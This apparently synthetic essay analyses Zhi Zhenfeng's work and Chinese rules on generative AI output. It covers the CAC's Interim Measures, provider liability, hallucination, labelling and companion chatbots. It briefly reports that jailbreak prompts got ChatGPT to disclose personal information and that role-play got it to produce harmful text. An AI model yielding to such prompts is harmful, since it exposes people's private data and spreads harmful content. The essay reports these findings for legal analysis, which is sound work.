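# Zhi Zhenfeng on governing the content that generative AI models produce

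## Zhi's 2023 article and the Chinese content rules behind it

In 2023 the Chinese legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋) published 《生成式人工智能大模型的信息内容治理》 ("Governing the information content of generative AI large models") in 《政法论坛》, a law journal of the China University of Political Science and Law. The article is on pages 34 to 48 of that year's fourth issue.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. "Information content governance" is the Chinese term for the laws, agencies and company duties that control what people and companies publish online. The title joins the two, which places a chatbot's answers under the body of law that deals with posts, videos and news. Other Chinese lawyers have analyzed the same systems under copyright or tort law. China wrote its content rules for human authors and the websites that carry their work, but a chatbot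 composes the text itself, which raises the question of who is responsible for it.

Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview about China's plans for a general AI law, identifies Zhi as a research fellow at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, and chief editor of a Blue Book on internet law (《网络法治蓝皮书》). In the interview, Zhi says one of the gaps legislators still have to fill is defining a "chain of responsibility", and wants the law to separate the responsibilities of those who develop a model, those who offer it as a service and those who use it. So three years after the article, Zhi still thought it was unsettled who is responsible for a model. However, the interview is about AI legislation as a whole and does not show what the 2023 article argued.

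### Large models and the arrival of ChatGPT

Generative AI services run on large models, which are neural networks with billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. To train a language model, engineers give it a very large amount of text and have it repeatedly predict which fragment comes next. Each wrong prediction shifts the parameters a little. The finished model answers a request by producing a likely continuation one fragment at a time, without having to look up a stored answer. The choice of each fragment usually involves some chance, so two people who ask the same thing can get different replies.

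A Renmin University report, *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, uses the term "large language model" only for networks with at least tens of billions of parameters. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, and the first version of ChatGPT ran on a successor of about the same size. Larger models gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as following instructions and working through a problem in steps.

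OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Chen's *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT", 2023), it had a million users within five days and more than a hundred million in under two months. Chinese companies, including Baidu and Alibaba, soon had their own chatbots.

Chinese regulators were used to services with hundreds of millions of users, but the source of a chatbot's text was new to them. When someone posts a banned sentence on a social network, the platform can trace it to an account and warn or remove the person behind it. A chatbot produces sentences that nobody wrote, and some of them are untrue. The commentator Tang Jingtai warned in *ChatGPT走红,但也带来治理风险* ("ChatGPT takes off, but also brings governance risks") that the chatbot's fluent inventions would make false information harder to govern.

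### The content rules before April 2023

In the 2026 interview, Zhi describes the Chinese rules that apply to AI as three layers. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law provide the general framework. The second layer is more specific and consists of statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The third consists of rules that ministries issue for particular technologies. Zhi approves of regulating pressing problems first and writing a comprehensive law when the subject is better understood, an approach Chinese officials call "small, fast and flexible" (小快灵). The duties that matter most for online content are in the lower two layers.

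The statute is the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 June 2017. The national legislature's standing committee passed it on 7 November 2016, according to the text in Lanzhou University's *网络安全法规摘编手册* (2021), a handbook of internet regulations. Article 47 (in the original numbering) binds "network operators", which covers practically any company with a website or an app. An operator must manage the information that its users publish. If it finds information that the law forbids, it must immediately stop transmitting it, remove it or take other steps to keep it from spreading, save a record and report the matter to the authorities. The duty to stop and report begins when the operator finds such information, but the duty to manage users' posts applies all the time, so an operator cannot just wait for complaints. In practice, operators use keyword filters and large teams of moderators.

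Article 47 leaves it to other laws to define what is forbidden. The Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem set out a much fuller scheme. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, released them in December 2019, and they took effect on 1 March 2020. The official text, the CAC's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), defines content governance as promoting "positive energy" (正能量) as well as dealing with illegal and harmful information. It assigns this work to government, companies, society and internet users. China Media Project's *Mass Line Content Control* (2020) highlighted the responsibility of every member of society to take part.

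The Provisions sort content into three classes and attach different duties to each.

| Class | Examples | Content producer | Content platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraged | Party theory and policy, economic and social achievements, "socialist core values" | Encouraged to make and publish it | Encouraged to show it in prominent places, such as home pages and hot-search lists |
| Harmful | Exaggerated headlines, celebrity scandal, sexual innuendo, gore, improper comment on disasters | Must take steps to prevent and resist making it | Must resist its spread, keep it out of prominent places, and act on it and report it when found |
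| Illegal | Endangering national security, subverting state power, defaming heroes and martyrs, obscenity, rumours that disrupt public order | Must not make, copy or publish it | Must not spread it, and must act on it and report it when found |

The harmful class is unusual because content in it need not break any other law, and several of its categories, such as vulgarity, are matters of taste. Producers must "prevent and resist" such content, a vaguer requirement than a ban, which gives the regulator more room to decide whether a producer has done enough.

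The rules, however, have no separate category for plain error. A false statement is illegal if it is a rumour that disrupts economic or social order, or if it defames somebody. A wrong date in an answer to a schoolchild's question is neither a disruptive rumour nor defamation. This gap hardly mattered while people wrote the posts, but it matters a good deal for software that routinely makes such mistakes.

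Hunton's *Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology Goes into Effect*, a law firm's summary, lists the actors as producers, platforms, users, industry associations and regulators. A content producer is an organisation or individual that makes, copies or publishes online content. A content platform is a company that provides the service that spreads content. A user is anyone who uses such a service, and users also must not publish illegal content in their posts, replies and comments. A person who watches videos on a site is a user, and becomes a producer as well by uploading one.

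Two later sets of rules covered particular technologies. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, extended regulation from posts to the software that selects and ranks them. Among other things, they required companies to give users a convenient way to turn recommendations off, as CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* explains. The rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media, took effect on 10 January 2023. They required companies that offer face-swapping, voice-cloning and similar tools to check inputs and outputs, and to label results that could mislead the public.

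### Why a chatbot does not fit

These rules all assume that somebody makes content, a platform carries it, and other people see it. Article 47 covers information that an operator's *users* publish. The 2020 Provisions give the maker and the carrier separate duties, and the carrier's are lighter in one important respect, since many of them begin only when the platform finds something that someone else has made. The recommendation rules fit this assumption less well, because they also cover algorithms that generate or synthesise content. But they require a company that finds unlabelled content of this kind to label it before transmitting it further, which is still a carrier's duty.

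Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a recent riot, and the reply falsely names a real shopkeeper as its organiser. The user did not write the accusation and has published nothing unless they pass it on. The model cannot be the producer, because a producer must be an organisation or an individual. The remaining candidate is the provider, the company that offers the chatbot to the public.

The provider could be the producer, since organisations count as producers and a company can reasonably be said to "make" what its software composes. But a producer must not make any illegal content, and the provider would bear that ban for every reply its model gives, including replies that no employee could have foreseen. A newspaper can comply with such a rule because an editor reads the copy before it is published, but nobody reads a chatbot's answers before the user does.

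The other possibility is to call the provider a platform, which would treat it more leniently. But a platform carries other people's content, and here the only other person is the user who typed a question. The usual remedy, deletion, also works badly. It removes a post for everyone, but deleting one reply leaves the parameters that produced it unchanged, so the next person to ask about the riot may get the same accusation in different words.

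The deep synthesis rules came closest to closing the gap. Officials signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and they cover software that generates text and answers questions. They also require providers to review the results, not just manage posts. China had therefore adopted some rules covering chatbots by the end of 2022. But the rules were designed mainly for cases where a person uses a tool to make a particular fake. Holding the user responsible still makes sense in those cases, though it makes less sense when the user wanted the truth and the model generated something false.

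Scholars writing after Zhi's article disagree about the provider's status. Yang (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, treats the provider as both content producer and platform manager. Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, criticizes the Chinese rules for not clearly separating providing content from providing a service, but still classes the provider as an ordinary network service provider. A third study, *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, proposes a new category on the ground that a provider is partly neutral infrastructure and partly involved in making the content. All three works concern compensation for private wrongs (Xiong's covers only copyright), and a court could treat a provider as a service for that purpose while the CAC treated it as a producer for its own purposes. Still, the disagreement suggests that the existing categories alone do not settle the matter.

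### Which version of the rules Zhi was discussing

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI services (the April draft) and took comments until 10 May, according to Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023), a law firm's bilingual analysis. The CAC approved the final text, the Interim Measures, on 23 May. Six other government bodies, including the ministries of education, science and public security, then had to agree, and the order is dated 10 July, according to the official text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The Interim Measures were published on 13 July and have been in force since 15 August 2023.

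Zhi's article dates from the same weeks. It appeared in the fourth issue of 《政法论坛》, which comes out every two months, so the issue was July's and the editors would have needed the article well before the middle of that month. The final text of the Interim Measures had existed since late May, but the public could not read it until 13 July. Zhi therefore almost certainly worked from the April draft. A scholar at a state academy might have heard what was changing, and authors sometimes add a late reference at the proof stage, but the article is very unlikely to discuss the Interim Measures in detail.

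The difference matters because the CAC changed a lot between the two texts. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, describe the final version as substantially revised in response to public comments. The lawyer Cai Peng compared the two in *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023) and found the final duties more restrained and the tone more encouraging to the industry. Even Article 1 changed. The draft names three statutes as its legal basis, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the Interim Measures add a fourth, the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. Any criticism that Zhi made of a provider's duties in the summer of 2023 therefore has to be read against the stricter April text, and some of it may concern wording that the CAC had dropped by the time the journal reached subscribers.

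## How large models create content risks

Zhi's 2026 interview does not show how the 2023 article classified the risks of large models. Other Chinese scholars have published differing classifications, but these are not evidence of what Zhi argued. The Renmin University report, from April 2026, sorts risky output by content into personal information, harmful information and false information. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* ("On the legal risks of generative AI and paths to governing them"), a legal study, sorts risks by stage. It lists violations of privacy and copyright under training, and hallucination (a model's invented statements), bias, loss of control and misuse under output. Neither list has a heading for ideology, but Ju Honglei and colleagues include one, according to Guo Jianan (2026).

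It matters to regulators whether a fault began in the model or with a user who set out to misuse it. The Renmin report offers a rough test for infringing content. If a loosely related request produces the content, the cause is probably in the training data. If the model repeated content that the user typed in, the cause is the user. The same test works fairly well for falsehoods. If someone asks when a bridge opened and gets the wrong year, the fault is in the model, but someone who requests a news story about a collapse that never happened is misusing it.

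### What the training data contains and lacks

Training rewards a model only for correctly predicting the next fragment of text, so a false sentence changes its parameters just as a true one does. If web pages repeat a myth about a vaccine more often than they correct it, the model may become more likely to produce the myth than the correction.

A model's output can even be more biased than its training data. If 70% of the training sentences about nurses call the nurse "she", a model that reproduced that proportion would write "she" 70% of the time, but a model set to pick the most likely word would write it every time. Guo credits Marcel Binz and colleagues with the general point that large models easily copy and amplify the prejudices in their data.

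Models also store some passages whole. The Renmin report describes an experiment in which researchers sampled 600,000 texts from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. At least 604 contained passages copied word for word from the training data, some of which included people's personal details. At that rate, about one in a thousand, a service that gave ten million replies a day would copy training data in about 10,000 of them.

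Gaps in the training data also create risks. The data contains nothing about events after training ended, and very little about most private individuals. Developers can fill some gaps by connecting the model to a search engine, but this brings in material they have not filtered. The Renmin report cites a 2023 test of ChatGPT and New Bing, Microsoft's early chatbot with web search. ChatGPT was fairly good at withholding personal information unless the researchers used a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. New Bing gave out personal information, including details that were not in its training data, in reply to simple prompts.

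### Why a likely sentence can be false

Cleaning the data would not stop all false output, because a model can produce a false sentence that appears nowhere in its training text. Generative models learn what statisticians call a joint probability distribution, as the Renmin report explains: how likely each whole combination of elements is. A language model builds this up one fragment at a time. For a sentence made of fragments w₁ to wₙ, the probability is

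P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the chance of a fragment given everything before it. Nothing in the formula refers to truth.

The model still tends to produce true statements, because many of them are common in its training text. Countless documents say that Paris is the capital of France. But suppose a user asks where a minor county official was born, and the training text mentions the official once or not at all. The text contains many sentences of the form "X was born in Y", so the model will almost certainly produce one with a real place name, but the choice of place will be close to random. This answer reads as smoothly as the one about Paris, so the user cannot tell from the wording which is reliable.

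The model could reply that it does not know. How often it does so depends partly on how developers score its answers. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when p is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only when p is above 75%.

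Two models with equal knowledge can therefore differ a lot in how many falsehoods they produce. Suppose neither can answer a certain 100 questions correctly. A model that guesses on 50 of them gives 50 wrong answers, while one that guesses on five and declines to answer the rest gives only five. So the technology alone doesn't determine how many fluent errors a model makes. However, a model that declines more often will sometimes withhold an answer it would have got right.

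### What human feedback adds

After the first round of training, developers usually adjust a model with human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the standard formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, raters prefer each answer half the time, and if A scores two points higher, they prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

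Training on raters' choices builds their preferences, and the written guidelines they work from, into the model. On a question about the status of Taiwan, for example, raters who follow Beijing's official position would choose different answers from raters instructed to describe both sides' claims. Two companies could therefore start from identical parameters and finish with models that answer the question differently.

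Wang and Dai (2025), in *生成式人工智能时代信息生态秩序的失衡风险与治理方案*, attribute invented, mistaken and misleading output to causes that include the training text, the objectives developers set, and the values of the people who fine-tune the model. Those values can cause mistakes, since raters who like confident answers will reward confident mistakes. But the claim conflates error with emphasis, because two accurate answers can still leave readers with different impressions.

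Outsiders can rarely check which values went into a model. The Future of Free Speech (2025), an organisation that studies free expression, examined eight developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and reported that only limited information was available on their training data and development.

### Misuse, and what happens after the answer

Some users want false or harmful output. The Renmin report gives the examples of fake news produced with misleading instructions and deepfakes produced with image generators. It also cites a 2023 study that found ChatGPT was more likely to produce harmful text when researchers told it to play a bad person. Such misuse requires a model that complies, so the internal and external causes often work together.

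In an experiment by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, testers gave ChatGPT false statements as prompts and got answers full of misinformation. The testers did this on purpose, but someone who believed the statements could have typed the same prompts. Under the Renmin test, the user would be at fault in both cases, which seems harsh on the sincere user, especially if the model could have corrected the mistake.

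A model's false answer misleads only the person who asked until somebody posts it, and then the public sees ordinary text with no sign of where it came from. The Renmin report argues that generative AI makes illegal and harmful material cheaper to produce and harder to recognise. It cites a study in which people could tell AI images from real ones about 62% of the time, not far above chance. Its figures for text are much lower, with people correctly identifying 10% of the AI texts and 17% of the human ones. These figures are hard to take at face value, because if people were choosing only between "human" and "AI", reversing every answer would have made them right more than 80% of the time.

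Detection software does not solve the problem either. According to the Renmin report, it sometimes flags human writing that resembles a model's, and it often misses AI text that a person has edited. The report also repeats a forecast that as much as 90% of online content could be AI-generated or AI-enhanced by 2026. "AI-enhanced" might even include a post whose author only used a chatbot to fix the grammar, so the forecast is a poor guide to how much false material is online.

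### Ideology and social stability

The political worry in the Chinese literature concerns the same path from data to feedback to the public. A foreign model may have learned mostly from English-language text, and foreign raters may have shaped its answers about Taiwan, Tibet or the Communist Party. A Chinese model could pick up similar positions from poorly filtered data. Either model might then shift the opinions of ordinary users, such as students who ask a chatbot about modern history.

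Huang and Yao (2024), in *"再塑造"与"高风险"* ("Reshaping" and "High Risk"), argue that generative AI makes "ideological erosion" harder to defend against and the production and spread of false information harder to detect. They also expect it to strengthen the influence of capital over public opinion, so their concern is as much about companies as about foreign governments. Their remedies include a stronger capacity to guide opinion and convey good values. Another 2024 study, *生成式人工智能虚假信息风险与治理研究*, argues that flawed data, opaque algorithms and the unexpected abilities of large models are increasing the risk of false information, and that this seriously threatens individual rights, social stability and national security. Zhi may have put the matter differently.

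Chinese law makes the same connection. Article 1 lists national security and the public interest among the aims of the Interim Measures. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. A model used only inside a laboratory may carry the same values as one in a phone app, but it has no public audience to influence.

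Foreign observers often see the security argument as a defence of state control. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the technology as a threat to the Communist Party's control over information and a source of concern about privacy, safety and fairness. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China combines strict information control with regulation that otherwise favours the industry. In her view, the Party draws its legitimacy from growth and nationalism as well as stability, so it wants the technology to succeed without strengthening civil society. Zhang also thinks AI's social harms have not yet become immediate threats to political stability.

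The two readings overlap, since a filter that stops a false rumour about a bank failure can also stop a true report of a protest. One way to separate them is to look at how models handle sensitive questions that have true answers. Ito and Takaguchi (2024), in *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲* ("Innovation and censorship of large language models in China"), measured how often models built with China's rules in mind avoided sensitive questions. The results suggested that their developers aim for good scores on general language tests and also for political acceptability, by having models decline such questions. Developers of non-Chinese models aimed mainly for the scores. A refusal withholds true answers as well as false ones, so this finding supports the control reading. However, the study dates from May 2024. The government's register listed 117 models at the end of that March, and newer ones may behave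 differently.

A count of refusals measures how a model behaves, not whether its slant changes what users believe. Someone who already has a firm view of a policy may not be swayed by a chatbot's slant, but a student who first learns about an event from a chatbot has less to compare the answer with, and may never notice an event that the model leaves out.

### Whether the risks are new

Some scholars doubt that generative AI adds any new kind of content risk. Jiawei Zhang (2024), in *China's Zero-risk Approach to Generative AI Governance?*, argues that language models merely replicate problems that the information marketplace already had. Rumour, prejudice and propaganda are much older than chatbots, and a model trained on flawed information will reproduce its flaws. The Renmin report gives this view some support by citing a finding that, in some conditions, propaganda from GPT-3 was only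 about as persuasive as propaganda written by people.

The objection is mostly right about the content itself, since a defamatory sentence is the same whoever composed it. But "replicate" does not describe invention very well. In the earlier example of the riot, the accusation against the shopkeeper need not have appeared anywhere before the model produced it. People invent accusations too, but they usually have a motive and an account that the platform can trace.

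The Renmin report's best reply is about how the content is produced. It is hard to tell from a model's parameters why it gave a particular answer, which makes the next bad answer hard to prevent. A model can also produce such material in bulk, so quickly that removing it afterwards is not enough. Neither point requires a new category of forbidden speech, and the harm to the reader may not be new.

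Zhi's 2026 call for a "chain of responsibility" fits this reply, but it leaves open whether Zhi thought the content risks themselves were new.

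## What model providers must do and when they are responsible

As Sun and Zeng point out in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the Interim Measures are China's first binding regulation on generative AI. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which Article 22 defines as any organisation or individual that uses the technology to offer a generative AI service. This includes offering it through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A travel company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model is therefore a provider to its customers. It is also a user of that firm's service, since the Measures define a user as anyone who generates content with a generative AI service. The Measures do not divide the duties between the two companies.

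Zhi's 2026 call to separate the responsibilities of developers, service companies and users would fill this gap. Someone would have to decide whether the developer or the service company cleans the data, and which of them answers complaints. The proposal differs from the Measures, but it would not clearly increase or reduce the total burden. The interview makes no proposals on particular duties such as data labelling or retraining, so it cannot be compared with the individual articles below.

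### Before launch

Article 7 of the Interim Measures covers training data. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the data's quality and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

The April draft was stricter. It required a provider to be able to *guarantee* those qualities, according to Han Kun Law Offices' (2023) comparison of the two versions, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*. Suppose a company trains a model on a billion web pages and 1% of them contain a false statement. To honour a guarantee, it would have to find all ten million of those pages. Under the final text, it could comply by dropping sites known for rumours and checking samples of the rest, although the Measures do not specify how much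 checking is enough.

Article 8 applies when people label data, for example by rating a model's answers. The provider must write clear and workable labelling rules, train the labellers, assess the quality of their work and check samples for accuracy. Under Article 19, officials can require a provider to explain its labelling rules, the sources and size of its training data, and how its algorithms work. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so they may learn what labellers were told without the public finding out.

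Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, in which the company registers its algorithm with the authorities. The draft required both for every generative AI product before its public launch, but the final article covers only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a phrase from older internet rules. This probably includes a general chatbot that discusses the news but not a tool that removes the background from photographs. Both requirements still applied in September 2026, when a law scholar at Tongji University described them in Shangguan News's *人工智能的四个“时代之问”，中国如何作答* (2026) as checks before a product reaches the market.

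### Banned output and accuracy

Article 4 lists the banned output. A service must uphold "socialist core values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power or separatism, endangers national security, harms the national image or undermines social stability. The article also bans promoting terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, as well as violence, obscenity and "false and harmful information" that the law prohibits. Most of this repeats the older content rules. Article 4 binds users of a service as well as its providers.

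The CAC changed the treatment of falsehood a good deal between April and July.

| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False content | Banned all false information, and anything that might disrupt economic or social order | Ban false and harmful information that the law prohibits |
| Accuracy | Output had to be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
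| After a violation | Filter the content, and retrain within three months so that it does not appear again | Stop and remove the content, and correct the problem by retraining or similar means, with no deadline |
| Report to the authorities | No such duty | Required when the provider finds illegal content |

A provider whose chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle would have broken the draft rule. Read literally, the draft would even have banned a short story that a user asked for, because fiction is not true. Under the final text, a factual mistake alone is not a violation, and compliance depends on whether the provider did enough to prevent such mistakes.

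With this change, regulators gave up demanding a result that no provider could deliver, but they still worried about falsehood. The official explanation of the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists the spread of false information first among the problems that the technology had caused.

### Marking, complaints and corrections

Article 12 requires providers to mark generated images, videos and similar content under the deep synthesis rules. The CAC and three other agencies expanded this duty in labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025. A provider must now add a visible or audible label to generated text, images, audio and video in the situations listed in the deep synthesis rules, which include chatbot conversations. It must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the file), identifying the content as AI-generated and naming the provider.

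Labeling works least well for text. A chatbot company may show the visible label on the screen around the answer instead of inside it, in which case someone who copies the answer into a post leaves the label behind. Copied text also carries no file metadata.

Article 15 requires a provider to offer a convenient way to complain, publish its procedure and response times, and tell people the outcome. Article 11 also lets individuals ask a provider to correct or delete their personal information. This is simple when the information is in a customer account but much harder when it is a false claim that a model keeps generating.

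When a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as retraining, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn them or restrict, suspend or terminate their service. It must also keep records and report the user. The draft allowed only suspension or termination, so the final version is more lenient with minor offenders, but it requires providers to give the state more information.

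Dropping the three-month deadline made sense, because the draft required providers to prevent a repeat, and retraining usually only makes a repeat less likely. If retraining cuts the rate of a false answer to a certain question from 1 in 100 replies to 1 in 100,000, and a million people ask that question, about ten of them will still get the false answer. The chance that nobody gets it is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or roughly 1 in 22,000. A filter that blocks the question would work better, but it would also block correct answers.

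Article 21 refers to existing statutes for penalties. Where those statutes set none, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The draft also included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for such cases, but the CAC removed them.

The statutes have since become harsher. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for failing to stop or remove banned information to 10 million yuan, 100 times the highest fine in the draft. The original duty concerned users' posts, so a provider could argue that it does not cover a model's own replies. The amendment also added an article on AI, which provides for state support for research and stronger risk monitoring but sets no detailed new duties for chatbot companies.

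### Treating the provider as the author

Article 9 settles the question that the older rules left open, at least for regulators. Providers must bear the responsibility of a producer of online content "according to law". The draft made them responsible as producers of whatever their product generated. The phrase "according to law", which was added after the draft, probably limits the responsibility to duties that other laws already place on producers, though this is not explicit in the article.

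There is a good argument for Article 9 when the user wants the truth, even though the model produces nothing until a user asks. Someone who asks how many people died in an accident chooses only the topic. The provider chose the training data and the raters' instructions, and it influenced how readily the model guesses. Of the two, only the provider can change the model before the next person asks. The argument is much weaker when a user requests a news report about 200 imaginary deaths, because the user supplied the false claim.

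Under Article 14, however, a provider's duty to remove content begins when it *finds* the content, as a platform's duty does. A provider is therefore responsible as an author and must also remove content as a platform would. Yang accepts this double status but tries to limit the provider's liability in private lawsuits. A provider that neglected its duty to check content would normally bear only supplementary liability, which means paying an appropriate share of what the main wrongdoer fails to pay, and could then recover the money from the wrongdoer. If the provider knew or should have known about the harm, it would be jointly liable for all of it.

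Zhi does not say in the 2026 interview whether a provider should count as a content producer. Separating the roles suggests that users should answer for some of what they do, but that is compatible with both Article 9 and a new legal category for providers. Chinese courts have not divided the responsibility in any general way either. According to the Shangguan article, they consistently refuse to treat AI as a legal person and place responsibility on developers, operators and users, the same three groups Zhi names.

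### A chatbot invents a flood's death toll

Suppose a river floods a county town overnight and the authorities have not yet published a death toll. A resident asks a chatbot how many people died, and it answers "43", a number it made up. The resident believes it and posts it on a social network, where thousands of people share it.

Under the April draft, the provider broke the rules as soon as the model answered, because the number was not true and accurate. Under the Interim Measures, one wrong answer to one person is probably not yet the "false and harmful information" that the law prohibits, but the provider must still show that it took effective measures to improve accuracy, for instance by training the model to say that no official figure exists. If the number causes panic, it becomes an illegal rumour. Once the provider learns of this, it must stop the model from repeating the number,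 correct the cause and report the matter.

Posting makes the resident a content producer too, and the resident must not publish illegal rumours. The 2025 labelling rules also require people who post AI-generated content to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) argue in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* that users ordinarily have a duty to check results as well as label them. Here that might mean looking for an official announcement before posting, which takes a minute. It would be unreasonable to expect the resident to investigate how the model found its number.

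The Criminal Law punishes people who invent a disaster report and spread it online, or who spread one that they know is false, if this seriously disrupts social order. The resident did neither, but someone who told the chatbot to write a convincing false report and then posted it could be guilty.

When the platform finds the rumour, it must act on it and report it. Under the labelling rules, it should also check uploaded files for the hidden label, but this post is plain text and has none. The platform marks the post as possibly AI-generated if the resident declares that the number came from AI. Otherwise, it can mark the post as suspected AI content only if it detects other signs, and a single sentence containing a number offers very few.

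Deleting the post does not change the chatbot, which may keep producing the claim that 43 people died. The platform has to report to the authorities, but the Interim Measures do not require it to tell the provider, and the platform may not know which chatbot was involved. So the provider may find out only from a complaint or an official.

A further question is whether the provider should pay compensation for what happened after the resident posted. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, thinks it should not, at least when a chatbot violates personality rights such as reputation. If the chatbot had also blamed a named dam engineer, Xu would exclude the harm caused by other people's use of the accusation. Xu would also keep damages low because the provider was only careless and a chatbot's reply usually reaches few people. More usefully, Xu suggests that the provider send a correction to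 users who saw the false content. This would also suit the death toll, since the provider may be able to identify everyone who received it from the chatbot.

### Objections to the scheme

Jiawei Zhang calls the list of banned content in Article 4 a "zero-risk policy" and argues that nobody can remove all content risk from a language model. The retraining example supports this. The change in the accuracy rule addresses part of the criticism, because a provider can now make mistakes without breaking the law. But Zhang is right about the text of Article 4, because the ban has no exception for a provider that took reasonable care.

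The best reply is that the Measures mostly regulate what happens after a failure. Article 14 is written on the assumption that illegal content will sometimes appear, and the sanctions in Article 21 start with a warning. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) even argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Measures offer the Chinese public little protection. Zhi and Zhang could both be right if the rules are strict but officials rarely enforce them. But a provider can't count on officials being lenient, so its safest response is to have its model refuse any question close to the content on the list.

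A safe harbour rule protects a service from liability for other people's content if the service acts promptly once notified. Such a rule would give model providers more certainty, and Yao Zhiwei and Li Zhuolin (2023) consider it together with content liability and information disclosure in *生成式人工智能内容风险的法律规制*. However, the rule is meant for other people's content, and a chatbot's answers come from the provider's own model. A provider that only had to wait for complaints would also have less reason to test its model before launch.

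Xiong has a partial solution for copyright, where a safe harbour would apply by analogy. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, the steps a provider must take could include changing the model's parameters. To apply this test to the flood, one would ask the chatbot the question 100 times. If it answered "43" 80 times, the provider would have to fix the model, but a number that came up only once would not justify retraining. The test would work less well if the model invented a different number each time, because no false answer would recur. A safe harbour against private lawsuits would also not release a provider from its duties to the CAC.

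Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, thinks the Measures reflect an earlier period of AI. They rely on sorting services by risk, holding platforms responsible and making algorithms transparent. But a large model can do many kinds of tasks, and the company that trains it often rents it to others who build the applications. A model that writes poems for one customer and medical advice for another is hard to assign a risk level.

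The Measures partly address this industry by covering programming interfaces and requiring lawful foundation models. Still, Qin's criticism holds for the duty to correct a model. If the travel company's chatbot produces illegal content, the company can add a filter or switch models, but it usually can't retrain a model that belongs to another firm. Zhi's "chain of responsibility" would have to deal with this case. Sheng Xiaobao, Liu Jinming and Yao Qian (2026), in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究*, a study from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, found a similar problem among regulators, where the roles of the police, the CAC and the industry ministry are unclear and overlap. Article 14 requires a provider to report to the "relevant" authority without naming it.

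The rules fit newer products even less well. Xie and Zhao (2026), in *当AI开始替你决策，犯错了谁担责*, report the view of Zhong Chun of Jinan University that governance should move from controlling content to controlling conduct, now that AI assistants press "send" and carry out tasks across several apps. Content rules remain useful when an assistant posts the false death toll by itself, but they were not meant to cover mistakes such as booking the wrong flight, which causes harm without producing any banned content.

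### Companion chatbots and the planned AI law

In April 2026 regulators issued rules on human-like chatbots. The rules focus more on how a conversation affects the user than on whether its content is legal. They cover AI companions, which Roeingh (2026) describes in *Love, Simulated* as chatbots made for personalised and emotionally intense interaction. A companion can encourage dependence without saying anything false or forbidden. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide.

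The April 2023 draft already required providers to keep all users from relying too much on generated content or becoming addicted to it. Article 10 of the Interim Measures narrowed the duty to minors, and the 2025 draft again protected adults as well.

The general AI law has moved much more slowly. China announced it in June 2023 and expected a first draft in late 2024, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. On 24 June 2025, delegates to the National People's Congress were still proposing such a law. According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, their proposal included clarifying legal obligations at each stage of an AI system's life.

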